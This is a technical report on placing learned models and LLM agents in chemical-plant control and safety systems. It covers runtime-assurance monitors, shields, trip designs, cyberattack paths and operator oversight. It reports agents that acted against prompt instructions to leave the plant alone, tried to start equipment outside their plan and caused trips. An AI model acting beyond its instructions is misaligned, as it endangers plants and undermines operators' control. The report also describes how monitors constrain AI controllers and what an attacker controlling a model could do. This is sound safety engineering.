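|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Recover from faults in a mixing plant and a stirred-tank reactor | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | Recovered in 88 of 90 runs and 74 of 90 runs | GPT-4o-mini tried to switch on equipment outside the plan | 33–52 seconds per run on average |
| Alhazmi | Keep the Tennessee Eastman process running through 13 scenarios | Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No trip in 153 of 156 runs | Acted in 40 of 60 runs that needed no action | Set at 3 minutes |
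| Vyas and Mercangöz | Recover from 20 fault scenarios in a reactor and distillation column | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Plant stopped in 5 to 15 scenarios, against 18 without agents | One agent brought a trip forward from 46 to 23 minutes | 8–405 seconds per decision on average |

The task was easier in the first of these studies because a separate monitor reported the failure to the agents. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the mixing plant in all 60 runs. GPT-4o-mini never left out necessary equipment, but when the main pump was worn, the model often tried to start that pump as well as the correct ones. Simulation caught such errors before they reached the plant, and the agent could then try again. If an agent found no acceptable plan in time, a safety system was designed to take control.

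Vyas and Mercangöz tested a harder case, with up to three faults at once. Their simulated plant had 11 safety instrumented functions that the agents could not alter or bypass. In the main set-up, the three better models reduced plant stops from 18 to between five and eight, with or without a check on their actions. In eight scenarios, however, much of the remedy was to start a standby pump, which ordinary logic can do automatically. The study included no such logic for comparison.

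When a drum was leaking, one unchecked agent lowered the drum's level set point, which drew out more liquid and made the plant trip sooner. In follow-up trials, the researchers gave agents an operating manual and more information about the process, but this did not consistently help. Several times, agents asked for more flow out of a drum that was already draining.

A second LLM call was an unreliable safeguard. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, adding a review by the same model increased stops from 9 to 11. For Llama 3.2 3B, stops rose from 13 to 15. The Llama model had only 7 stops when fixed rules checked its actions. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

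Alhazmi's study is the most useful for judging whether an agent adds anything, because it compares agents with good conventional control. The conventional control avoided every trip and made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres per run compared with 987 to 1,058 for the agents. The agents often acted needlessly, despite instructions in the prompt to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. These needless actions usually did no serious harm.

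Besides the trip described earlier, in which a model drained a vessel, two runs ended in trips. In one, Claude Sonnet-5 at a low reasoning setting mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve and applied the right remedy too late. At a high setting, it handled the same scenario without a trip. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests a trade-off between decision quality and speed, because more reasoning usually takes longer. In the other run that tripped, GLM-5.2 found the correct cause and began to fix it. Half an hour later it switched to a diagnosis of a feed loss that had not happened, and its next actions eventually caused the trip.

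None of these studies properly tests a shutdown decision. The agents in Alhazmi's study could command an orderly shutdown, but no run ended in one, including the three that tripped. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their agents no shutdown command and counted every plant stop against them, even though stopping may be the right response to some faults. In four scenarios involving a loss of condenser cooling, they found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A high success rate in these studies mostly means that an agent is good at keeping a plant running, rather than at knowing when to stop it.

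The studies also used small or mid-range models, so they probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 could do. Better models should diagnose faults more accurately, but they would not necessarily answer within a guaranteed time or move out of technology class III.

### The strongest case for an agent

In some dangerous situations, no single reading crosses its threshold until late. Suppose a reactor's coolant flow has fallen slightly, its stirrer is drawing more power, and its temperature is a degree below normal, all within acceptable limits. The shift log says that operators switched to a new batch of feed that morning, and a laboratory report shows that the batch contains less catalyst than usual. Together these could mean that unreacted feed is building up and may later react all at once. An experienced operator might notice this, but a trip based only on pressure would not.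 A conventional neural network fitted to sensor data could not use the log or the report.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs can make this kind of diagnosis. In all 15 of Alhazmi's runs with a dangerous disturbance, Claude Sonnet-5 at the high setting named a correct cause at least once. In the study by Vyas and Mercangöz, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios, compared with 14 for a set of fixed rules. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues see the most value in agents where engineers have not listed every fault in advance. They advise against using an agent where existing rules already cover the problem or where the process needs a response within milliseconds.

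Speed matters less for these slow hazards. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, a change in feed composition took about four hours to push the pressure to its trip limit. An agent that needed three minutes to decide would have plenty of time to warn an operator or to order a shutdown itself.

It is hard to know when to believe the agent. Claude Sonnet-5's first diagnosis was right in only ten of its 39 runs at the high setting, though it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22. An agent that ordered a shutdown on its first diagnosis would often act for the wrong reason, while one that waited for its diagnosis to settle would lose some of its advantage.

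Needless trips would also be a problem. In the 60 runs where the agents should have done nothing, which total 120 days of operation, an agent caused one trip. That is about three a year, well above the one a year that the earlier cost example could justify. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on a single trip and most of these runs included a deliberate disturbance, but it suggests that an agent should spend a long time advising operators before anyone lets it order a shutdown.

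### Honeywell's agents at Ruwais

At least one supplier has taken AI agents into a working plant's control room. In June 2026 Honeywell announced Experion Cognition, an AI-enabled control system platform, and a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026).

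Honeywell says the platform makes recommendations and automated decisions, and that its agents detect abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. According to Honeywell, this can reduce mistakes and downtime, let each operator take on more, and help less experienced staff run a plant as a veteran would. The company also says the platform improves safety.

These are the vendor's claims about its own product. Borouge International, its partner in the project, reports "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency and better reliability, and plans further work before deciding how widely to use the system. These statements don't measure how often the system misses a needed action or takes a needless one. Honeywell calls the software "AI-powered agents", which doesn't necessarily mean language models.

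Little seems to be public about how the agents relate to the safety instrumented system (SIS). The description fits a system that supervises ordinary control and does not interfere with the trips. A prospective buyer should ask whether the agents can write to the SIS, apply a bypass or reset a trip, and whether the number of demands on the SIS changed during the trial.

Other suppliers describe a more limited role for AI. At an industry event the same month, a panel that included executives from Lummus Digital and Yokogawa said AI would not replace process control systems, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026). The panellists considered the Middle East the furthest along in adopting industrial AI and said North American companies were more cautious, partly because of disappointing earlier digital experiments.

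### Drafting and checking trip logic offline

An LLM can also help program a trip without helping to operate it. It might draft the reactor's 2oo3 program, which an engineer then checks and loads into an ordinary logic solver. The model can take ten minutes or give a different answer each time, because the program that reaches the plant is fixed and repeatable. Hostile text is still a risk if the model reads untrusted documents, but people and other tools have a chance to catch a bad draft before it is used.

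Suppose the model responds to the request with a program that wrongly averages the three pressures and trips when the average exceeds 3,000 kPa. If two transmitters read 3,010 kPa and the third is stuck at 2,600 kPa, the average is 2,873 kPa and the valve stays open. A model checker such as CERN's PLCverif would find this error, because the specification requires a trip whenever any two transmitters read above the limit.

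Researchers have already combined the two kinds of tool. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes Agent4PLC, in which several LLM agents work on industrial control programs and a further step verifies the code. The paper also mentions proposals to use agents in failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the consequences.

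Verification only finds departures from the specification. If the model's program reopened the valve as soon as the pressure fell, and nobody had specified a manual reset, the checker would accept the program. People therefore need to write the specification themselves or review it carefully. If the same LLM drafts both the specification and the program, the same misunderstanding could appear in both, and the checker would not detect it.

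Using an LLM to check logic that people have written is less risky. For example, it could compare a cause-and-effect matrix with the program and list the differences, or look for proof tests that nobody updated after a change. If it overlooks an error, the plant is no worse off, as long as engineers do not review less thoroughly because they trust the tool.

The current edition of IEC 61508 separates offline tools into those that can't affect the program, those that might fail to reveal an error, and those that could introduce one. An LLM that reviews logic is in the second group, and an LLM that writes logic is in the third, which has the strictest requirements.

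IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, for the third edition, goes further by including a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools. The annex covers planning how to use and qualify a tool, classifying the tool by its use, and documenting it for its users. Classification by use suits an LLM because the same model could write a trip program for one engineer and tidy a report for another. The final wording may differ.

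Qualifying the LLM itself would still be difficult. Engineers can build confidence in a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, by testing one version thoroughly and continuing to use it. An LLM may produce a different program from the same request, so a good record on earlier requests is weaker evidence that the next program will be correct. It is more practical to treat every draft of trip logic as untrusted and verify it in full, which is feasible for logic as simple as the reactor's vote.

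## Which plant designs let a learned model act without weakening the trip?

Four designs let a learned model act while the plant runs. All four keep the conventional pressure transmitters, logic solver and shutdown valve, and the harm a bad model can do depends mainly on how it connects to that equipment. An LLM that drafts trip logic offline is not among these designs because it has no connection to the running reactor.

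TR 5469 lists several architectural measures for systems that contain AI. A system can detect faults and switch away from the AI, supervise it with constraints that keep behaviour within safe limits, or use redundant and diverse components. Each of the designs relies on at least one of these measures or on a separate conventional safety function.

### A learned controller above an untouched SIS

In the simplest design, the learned controller reads the BPCS transmitters and sends set points for feed and cooling to the BPCS, which moves the ordinary control valves. The SIS has separate transmitters, logic and a shutdown valve, and the controller cannot write to any of them. If the controller wrongly drives the pressure to 3,000 kPa, the trip still closes the shutdown valve on the feed.

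Handling a controller that stops sending set points takes more thought. If the controller crashed while raising the feed rate, the BPCS would hold the last set point indefinitely. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the controller repeats every second or so. If the heartbeat stops for ten seconds, the BPCS gradually returns to set points that engineers chose in advance. This works only if the plant keeps its conventional control loops tuned and ready.

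Leaving the SIS alone does not keep the plant as safe as before, because the risk also depends on how often the trip has to act:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFDavg

Suppose a trip has a PFDavg of 0.01 and faces 0.1 demands a year under conventional control. It will fail on demand about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller raises the demand rate to 0.5 a year, the same trip will fail about once in 200 years, making hazardous events five times as frequent. Restoring the original interval would require a PFDavg of 0.002, which means replacing a SIL 1 function with a SIL 2 one. A good controller could also reduce demands, and halving the original rate to 0.05 a year would lower the failure frequency to about once in 2,000 years.

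Finding out which of these has happened takes a long time. Even if a controller had raised the demand rate to 0.5 a year, there would be a 61% chance of no demand in its first year. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take 30 plant-years without a demand. Engineers can find out sooner by counting smaller excursions. If the pressure used to reach the 2,850 kPa alarm ten times a year and now reaches it four times a month, they should investigate without waiting for a trip.

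A learned controller can also make each demand harder to handle. The reactor's trip has 30 seconds to act because the pressure rises at no more than 10 kPa per second. If the controller opened the feed and cut the cooling together and the pressure rose at 25 kPa per second, the trip would have 12 seconds, less than the 15 the valve needs. Engineers can prevent this with fixed limits in the BPCS on how far and how fast the controller may move each set point.

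Limiting each set point separately may not be enough. In Alhazmi's simulation, five adjustments each passed an automatic check but together drained a vessel. Hazard analysts therefore have to consider the worst combination of permitted outputs, even if no operator would choose it, and confirm that a safety function covers the result.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance adds a simple, trusted monitor that overrides the learned controller before the process leaves a safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a US Air Force example in which the main controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

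The most common form is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller that engineers trust, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers. On the reactor, the learned controller would propose feed and cooling settings, and the backup would be a conventional routine that cuts the feed and opens the cooling fully. Both would act through the BPCS, below the trip at 3,000 kPa, which would stay unchanged.

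*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the state the process would reach one step later under the proposed command. If that state is inside the safe region, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The safe region contains only the states from which the backup can still recover, so it is smaller than the set of states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

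For the reactor, let p be the pressure and r its rate of rise in kPa per second. Suppose the backup takes two seconds to have any effect and then reduces r by 1 kPa per second every second. The pressure peaks at:

peak = p + 2r + r²/2

The plant wants the backup to keep the peak below 2,950 kPa, so that it doesn't cause a trip. The switching boundary follows directly.

| Rate of rise (kPa per second) | Switch to the backup at |
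|---|---|
| 0 | 2,950 kPa |
| 5 | 2,927 kPa |
| 10 | 2,880 kPa |
| 20 | 2,710 kPa |

A fixed alarm at 2,850 kPa would be too late for the fastest rise and needlessly early for the slower ones.

The boundary is only as reliable as the model of the backup used to set it. If a dirty heat exchanger halved the backup's braking effect, switching to the backup at 2,880 kPa with the pressure rising at 10 kPa per second would let the pressure peak at 3,000 kPa and trip the plant. Designing for the dirty heat exchanger would lower the boundary to 2,830 kPa. The usual drawback of this design is that it would then leave the learned controller less room to operate.

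Real reactors rarely have such a simple formula. For more complex systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe two options. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, which makes the check very fast, but the methods scale badly and often give a region much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup at every step and accept a command only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. This allows a larger region but depends on an accurate simulation, and errors grow the longer the recovery takes.

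In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine the two by calculating safe regions for several backup controllers in advance and selecting among them as conditions change. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, and the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. Speed should therefore not be an obstacle on a reactor. However, two numbers were enough to describe the robot's position relative to its path, and a reactor's temperatures and concentrations would be much harder to cover.

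Engineers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the process is safe, it may drive the process straight back to the safety boundary, and the two controllers could alternate every few seconds and wear out the valves. A latched design leaves the backup running the process until a separate condition is met, such as ten minutes below 2,750 kPa and an operator's approval.

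If the learned controller stops sending commands, the monitor treats the missing command as unsafe and switches away from that controller. This is the switching measure in TR 5469, and the boundary provides another measure from TR 5469, supervision with constraints.

### Barrier functions and shields

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It measures the distance to the boundary and limits how fast the process may use that distance up. For the reactor, a simple version would be:

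allowed rate of rise ≤ 0.1 × (2,950 − p)

The pressure may rise at up to 10 kPa per second at 2,850 kPa, only 2 kPa per second at 2,930 kPa, and not at all at 2,950 kPa. If the learned controller outputs a feed rate that would raise the pressure at 6 kPa per second when it is at 2,930 kPa, the filter finds the closest feed rate that keeps the rise within 2 kPa per second. The learned controller keeps most of its influence, and the valves move gradually. This version assumes that the feed affects the pressure immediately. If the effect were delayed by several seconds, engineers would need a function that also accounts for the rise still to come from earlier feed changes.

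The guarantee holds only if obeying the limit keeps the process inside the safe region and some available action always obeys the limit. The second condition can fail when a valve is already fully closed or two limits conflict. Jäger and colleagues warn that the calculation may then have no solution or may finish too late. The plant still needs a fixed backup action for those cases.

Sources disagree about how smoothly these filters work. Hobbs and colleagues present smooth corrections as the filters' main advantage over switching. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a weakness, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the limit on and off repeatedly. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may chatter when transmitters are noisy. A plant should test the filter with real sensor noise.

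Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, often call such a mechanism a shield and also use it during training. A controller trained with a shield may never learn what happens without it, so the plant should keep the same shield in service.

### What runtime assurance has to prove

The main attraction of runtime assurance is that its safety argument does not depend on the learned controller, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. They have to show that the boundary is right for the worst credible disturbance, that the backup works from everywhere inside it, and that the switch and sensors are reliable. Morikawa and Matsubara add that engineers must also look for faults that could disable the learned component and its monitor together, or spread from one to the other. A single stuck pressure transmitter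 would be one such fault.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The demand calculation shows why. Suppose the learned controller heads out of the safe region four times a year, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it one time in ten, which is the best rate IEC 61511 lets a plant claim for a layer in the control system. Those failures add 0.4 demands a year to the original 0.1, for the 0.5 in the earlier example. To add no more than 0.01, the monitor and backup could fail at most one time in 400, and the plant would have to build and assess them as a safety function.

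ASTM's standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft could serve as a starting point, but it does not cover process plants. Researchers have begun to address plants directly. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) covers finding safe boundaries and certifying reinforcement learning for continuous processes, and *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) places an auditable gate around an AI supervisor.

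### Safe reinforcement learning in simulated reactors

Training alone rarely kept controllers within limits in a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 controllers to set the reactor's feed and cooling directly, with limits on variables such as temperature. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and just two of those stayed within limits in more than 95% of the recorded states.

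They also trained controllers to choose only the 14 settings of a recipe that experts had designed, such as how quickly to increase the feed, while ordinary control loops handled everything else. The best of these controllers broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner, on average, than the manually tuned recipe.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tested a controller on a simulated reactor with a safety limit of 420 K. The controller aimed to stay within a tighter limit than the real one, and the researchers used simulations to adjust the margin until violations were rare enough.

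| Experiment and controller | Violations | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Brandner and Lucia, best direct control | 1.54% of states | Slower than the manual recipe |
| Brandner and Lucia, recipe settings only | None in 50 batches | Over an hour faster than the manual recipe |
| *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, no margin | 44% of batches | 680 mol of product |
| *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with margin | 9% of batches | 532 mol |
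| Predictive control in the same study | 66% of batches | 714 mol |

The margin reduced output by 22%, and one batch in 11 still had a violation, or about 33 a year at one batch a day. If the plant had set its trip at 420 K, each violation would be a demand on the SIS, so a reactor run this way would be unacceptable however good its SIS was. The comparison with predictive control is a little unfair, because that controller had no margin for uncertainty and a real plant would add one. The loss of output also varies by process. In the study's other example, which grows a pigment in algae-like bacteria, the margin cut violations from 82% of batches to 1% and reduced output by less than 2%.

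Much of this research only requires the controller to keep violations below a threshold on average, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this doesn't rule out individual violations. The recipe result is much more encouraging, but 50 batches without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of batches would break a limit. The result's main lesson for the reactor is that restricting what a model can change may work better than penalising it for mistakes.

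Filters offer stronger protection. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes methods in which a backup controller takes over whenever the learned one can't guarantee that the process will stay within its limits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on a simulated vehicle. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe and reduced violations significantly. The other simulated a recovery at each step and had no violations. The second filter could guarantee safety because the vehicle is always safe once it stops. A reactor that is safe once its feed is closed has the same advantage, but one containing a half-finished reaction does not.

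### A learned channel that can only trip

In the third design, the learned model can close the shutdown valve on its own. The logic solver powers the solenoid valve through a series relay contact that the model's computer controls. Either one can cut the power, but restoring it requires both. The conventional 2oo3 vote is unchanged.

A wiring fault can turn a trip-only model into a veto. If the model's cabinet had its own 24-volt supply and a damaged cable connected that supply to the solenoid valve, the valve would stay open after the logic solver had switched off its output. The contact should therefore carry no power of its own. A second solenoid valve on the same air line avoids the shared circuit, provided either valve can vent the air by itself.

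If the model also reads the three safety transmitters, it needs isolated copies of their signals, so that a short circuit in its computer can't pull down the readings that reach the logic solver. Separate temperature and flow sensors are better still and provide the diversity that TR 5469 describes.

When the model is wrong, the plant either stops needlessly or falls back on the conventional trip. Designers must also choose what happens when the model sends no signal. If the contact opens, every computer crash stops the plant. Four crashes a year at $2 million each would cost $8 million, more than three times the $2.5 million a year that the model saved in the earlier example of an uncovered hazard. If the contact stays closed, production continues without the extra protection, and a broken cable could disable the model unnoticed.

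If the model stops sending output, an alarm and a prompt repair are enough unless the plant claims risk-reduction credit for the model. In that case, the loss of output amounts to a bypass and needs compensating measures. For example, the basic process control system (BPCS) could lower the feed to a rate at which reactant can't build up dangerously, which costs much less than a full stop.

Engineers can prove directly that the model does not interfere with the conventional trip. They can switch the model's computer off, overload it, short its cables and force its output both ways, checking each time that the trip still closes the valve on time. They also have to show that false trips are rare and that the reactor can stop safely at any stage. If the plant claims credit for the model, they must also show that the model rarely misses a demand.

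Plant designers could take their priorities from the F-16 system. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third, and this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Operators would likely treat a learned trip the same way.

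### A learned model that adjusts the trip limit

In the fourth design, the model proposes a trip limit, and fixed logic in the SIS clamps the limit to a permitted range before comparing it with the pressure. This is also supervision with constraints, but the model influences the safety function itself.

The upper bound has to leave the valve time to close before the pressure reaches the vessel's design limit:

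highest safe limit = 3,300 − 10 × 15 = 3,150 kPa

With a margin of 50 kPa, the upper bound is 3,100 kPa. The lower bound might be 2,800 kPa, far enough above normal operation to avoid frequent trips. A wrong proposal can at worst trip the plant early or leave the limit at 3,100 kPa. If the model stops sending proposals, the logic reverts to a fixed value, such as the original 3,000 kPa.

The safety of this design depends entirely on the bound. If analysis has shown that 3,100 kPa is safe in every condition, the plant could fix the limit there permanently and have the fewest spurious trips. The model could then help only by tripping earlier, which a separate trip-only channel can do without changing the SIS. If 3,100 kPa is safe only for slow-reacting product grades, a model that misclassifies a fast grade as slow delays a trip that the plant needs, so the design gives the model a temporary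 veto over the trip.

The best evidence for the design is indirect. Brandner and Lucia's recipe controllers also set numbers within a structure experts had designed, but those numbers controlled production. There seems to be no published experiment in which a model adjusts the limits of a real safety function.

If engineers still want adjustable limits, they could avoid a data link by validating two limits, 2,900 and 3,000 kPa, and using one relay contact to select between them. A broken wire would select the lower limit. The model could then choose only between two settings that are safe for every grade, and engineers could test each one like any other trip. They would also need to prevent a switch to the lower limit when the pressure is already above it, or accept an immediate trip.

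### When stopping is itself dangerous

All four designs are easier to defend if closing the feed makes the reactor safe, but a half-finished reaction may still need cooling, stirring or an inhibitor for hours. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that industrial robots can also create new risks if they stop midway through an action. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approved exit states for a machine that loses its authority to act, and tests that withdraw that authority at random moments.

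On the reactor, losing the learned controller should start a staged fallback rather than an immediate full stop:

1. The BPCS rejects the model's commands and returns to conventional set points.
2. If the temperature keeps rising, it stops the feed but keeps the cooling and stirring running.
3. If that fails, the SIS injects an inhibitor to stop the reaction.
4. If the pressure still rises, the relief system empties gas to a safe place.

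Each stage needs a deadline. Suppose a loss of cooling leaves 20 minutes before the runaway becomes unstoppable, the inhibitor takes five minutes to mix in, and it takes eight minutes to tell whether stopping the feed (stage 2) is working. Stage 2 must then begin within seven minutes. If the model took ten minutes trying to save the batch, the plant would have to inject the inhibitor before it was clear whether stopping the feed was enough, or risk injecting it too late.

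An early stage also mustn't undermine a later one. Hobbs and colleagues call this viability, meaning a safe action must always remain available. For example, if a controller stopped the stirrer to reduce the load on a failing power supply, the inhibitor would be nearly useless because nothing would mix it in.

Engineers should fix the order and the deadlines in ordinary logic after analysing each phase of the batch. A model may help identify the reactor's current phase, but if the sequence depends on the model's output, an error could select a dangerous exit. It is safer to identify the phase from the valve positions and batch steps that the control system already records. Tests should interrupt the model in every phase, including those that last only a few minutes, and measure how long the change takes to reach the valves.

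### Keeping the model's connections away from the SIS

The arithmetic above treats demands and trip failures as independent, but an attacker can cause both. In 2017, attackers who had entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the workstation used to program its safety controllers and loaded malicious software, later named Triton, into them. Some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. With more care, the attackers might have been able to disable the trips unnoticed and then push the process into a dangerous state.

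A learned model makes such an attack easier if it connects the SIS to other systems. Models need data from many systems, regular software updates and sometimes a cloud service. If the server that runs the learned controller could also reach the safety controllers, one intrusion could both raise the pressure and disable the trip, and a PFDavg of 0.005 would no longer describe the trip's chance of failing on demand.

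In the safest arrangement, data flows only from the SIS to the model. The SIS can send its readings and trip status through a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the model can learn from the data but can't send anything back. CISA and its partners also recommend audited staging areas for data that has to leave the control network.

A model that acts needs some path into the SIS, and that path should carry as little as possible. The following table covers the case where an attacker completely controls the model but cannot reach the SIS by another route.

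| Design | Path from the model to the plant | Worst the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Set points to the BPCS, within fixed limits | Create repeated demands on the trip |
| Controller with runtime assurance | The same, through the monitor | Force repeated switches to the backup |
| Trip-only channel | One relay contact | Stop the plant, or withhold the extra trip |
| Adjustable limit | One contact that selects between two validated limits | Cause early trips, or keep the higher limit |

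The second row holds only if the monitor runs on separate hardware, because the attacker could first switch off a monitor that shared a server with the learned controller. In the last two rows, replacing the contact with a data link would make the design much harder to defend, because software that can write one number to a safety controller may also be able to write others.

Some connections are unplanned. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access, so owners should ask vendors what AI each device contains and whether they can disable it. An LLM that helps write trip logic is another risk. If it ran on the SIS engineering workstation, it would be on the same type of computer that Triton's attackers compromised. Engineers should run it on a separate computer, verify the finished program and transfer only that program. They should also keep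 the safety controller's key switch in the position that blocks program changes, except during an authorised modification.

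## What oversight must people keep once a learned model is running?

Even when a model is well isolated, people still have to decide, for example, whether to act on its warnings, when to disconnect it and whether to accept a new version. Operators can make some of these decisions during an emergency, but only if they have enough time.

### What an operator's response is worth

In process safety, an operator who responds to an alarm can count as a layer of protection. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) sets out the usual conditions. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, decide what to do, do it and be out of danger within a maximum allowable response time, which should be at most half the process safety time. The allowable time should also be more than five minutes for a response from the control room,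 and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant.

A response that meets these conditions is usually credited with a risk reduction factor of up to 10. For a higher factor, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies claim no risk reduction for alarms, while others claim a factor of 100.

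Even a risk reduction factor of 10 needs evidence that operators succeed 90% of the time, and Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether plants do enough to ensure this. Bridges suggests that each operator may need to practise each response once a year, at least at first. At that rate, a team of 15 operators would need two years to complete the 29 trials without a failure that a claim of 90% success requires, as it does for a model.

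For the reactor, the oversight people must keep depends on the hazard. The table compares the fast pressure rise with the earlier example of a cooling loss that becomes an unstoppable runaway after 20 minutes.

| | Pressure rising at 10 kPa per second | Loss of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Longest allowable response | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Credit for a control room response | None | Up to a factor of 10 |
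| Credit for a response in the plant | None | None, because 10 minutes is not more than 10 |

In the loss of cooling, an operator might take one minute to notice the alarm, four to diagnose the problem, one to decide and one to start injecting the inhibitor. The inhibitor needs five more minutes to mix in, so the reaction would stop after 12 minutes. For the fast pressure rise, the plant can't claim the credit for operator response that would have lowered the trip's required rating from SIL 2 to SIL 1 in the earlier hazard analysis.

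A learned model could give the operator more time to respond. If a dirty heat exchanger weakened the cooling and the temperature alarm sounded only after 12 minutes, eight of the 20 minutes would remain. Half of that is four minutes, which is too short for any credit. If a model detected the problem immediately, all 20 minutes would remain, and half of that is ten.

The credit for an operator's response to a warning covers the whole chain, including the model that gives the warning. If the model misses one event in 20 and the operator fails one time in 20, the chain fails about one time in ten, which is just good enough for a risk reduction factor of 10. If the model misses one event in five and the operator's failure rate stays the same, the factor falls to about four. The warning must also be independent of whatever caused the upset. Bridges gives no credit to an operator for correcting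 an upset that the same operator caused, and it seems sensible to apply this rule to a learned controller that also provides the warning.

### What "human in the loop" means at each speed

The phrase "human in the loop" promises very different things depending on the time available for a response:

- **Under five minutes:** people can set the model's limits beforehand and review its decisions afterwards. They can't reliably approve or correct a decision as it happens.
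- **Five to ten minutes:** a control room operator can carry out a response that they have practised.
- **Over ten minutes:** someone can also act out in the plant, for example by closing a valve by hand.
- **Hours:** the operator can check the model's diagnosis against laboratory results and call an engineer. Human approval means the most here.

Where a model may order an extra trip and the operator has several minutes to respond, designers also have to choose what happens if the operator does nothing. On a reactor that can stop safely, it is usually better for the trip to go ahead unless the operator cancels it. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the result is then at most a needless trip, whereas a trip that needed approval would be missed. Cancelling should affect only the model's request and never the conventional trip.

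### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested it in *Misuse of automation* (2010) with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against the raw readings. The researchers trained the students to find faults without the aid and warned them to check every diagnosis.

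After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Five of these 11 students had looked at every reading they needed to spot the mistake. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice.

The effect of this bias depends on how often the aid is wrong. If a diagnostic aid were wrong in one emergency in ten and operators followed a fifth of its wrong diagnoses, bias would add about two percentage points to their failure rate. In Alhazmi's simulation, Claude Sonnet-5's first diagnosis was wrong in 29 of 39 runs. If operators followed a fifth of those wrong diagnoses, bias would add about 15 points, more than the entire one-in-ten allowance for operator failure, although they would probably soon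 learn to distrust such an aid.

Training should include wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared 24 participants who had either experienced missed alarms in training or only been told that they might occur. The only difference was that those who had experienced them overlooked fewer faults when the aid stayed silent. They still followed wrong diagnoses.

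Experts may be less prone to automation bias than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of the bias in seven studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise probably helps, but plant managers shouldn't assume it's enough to prevent automation bias.

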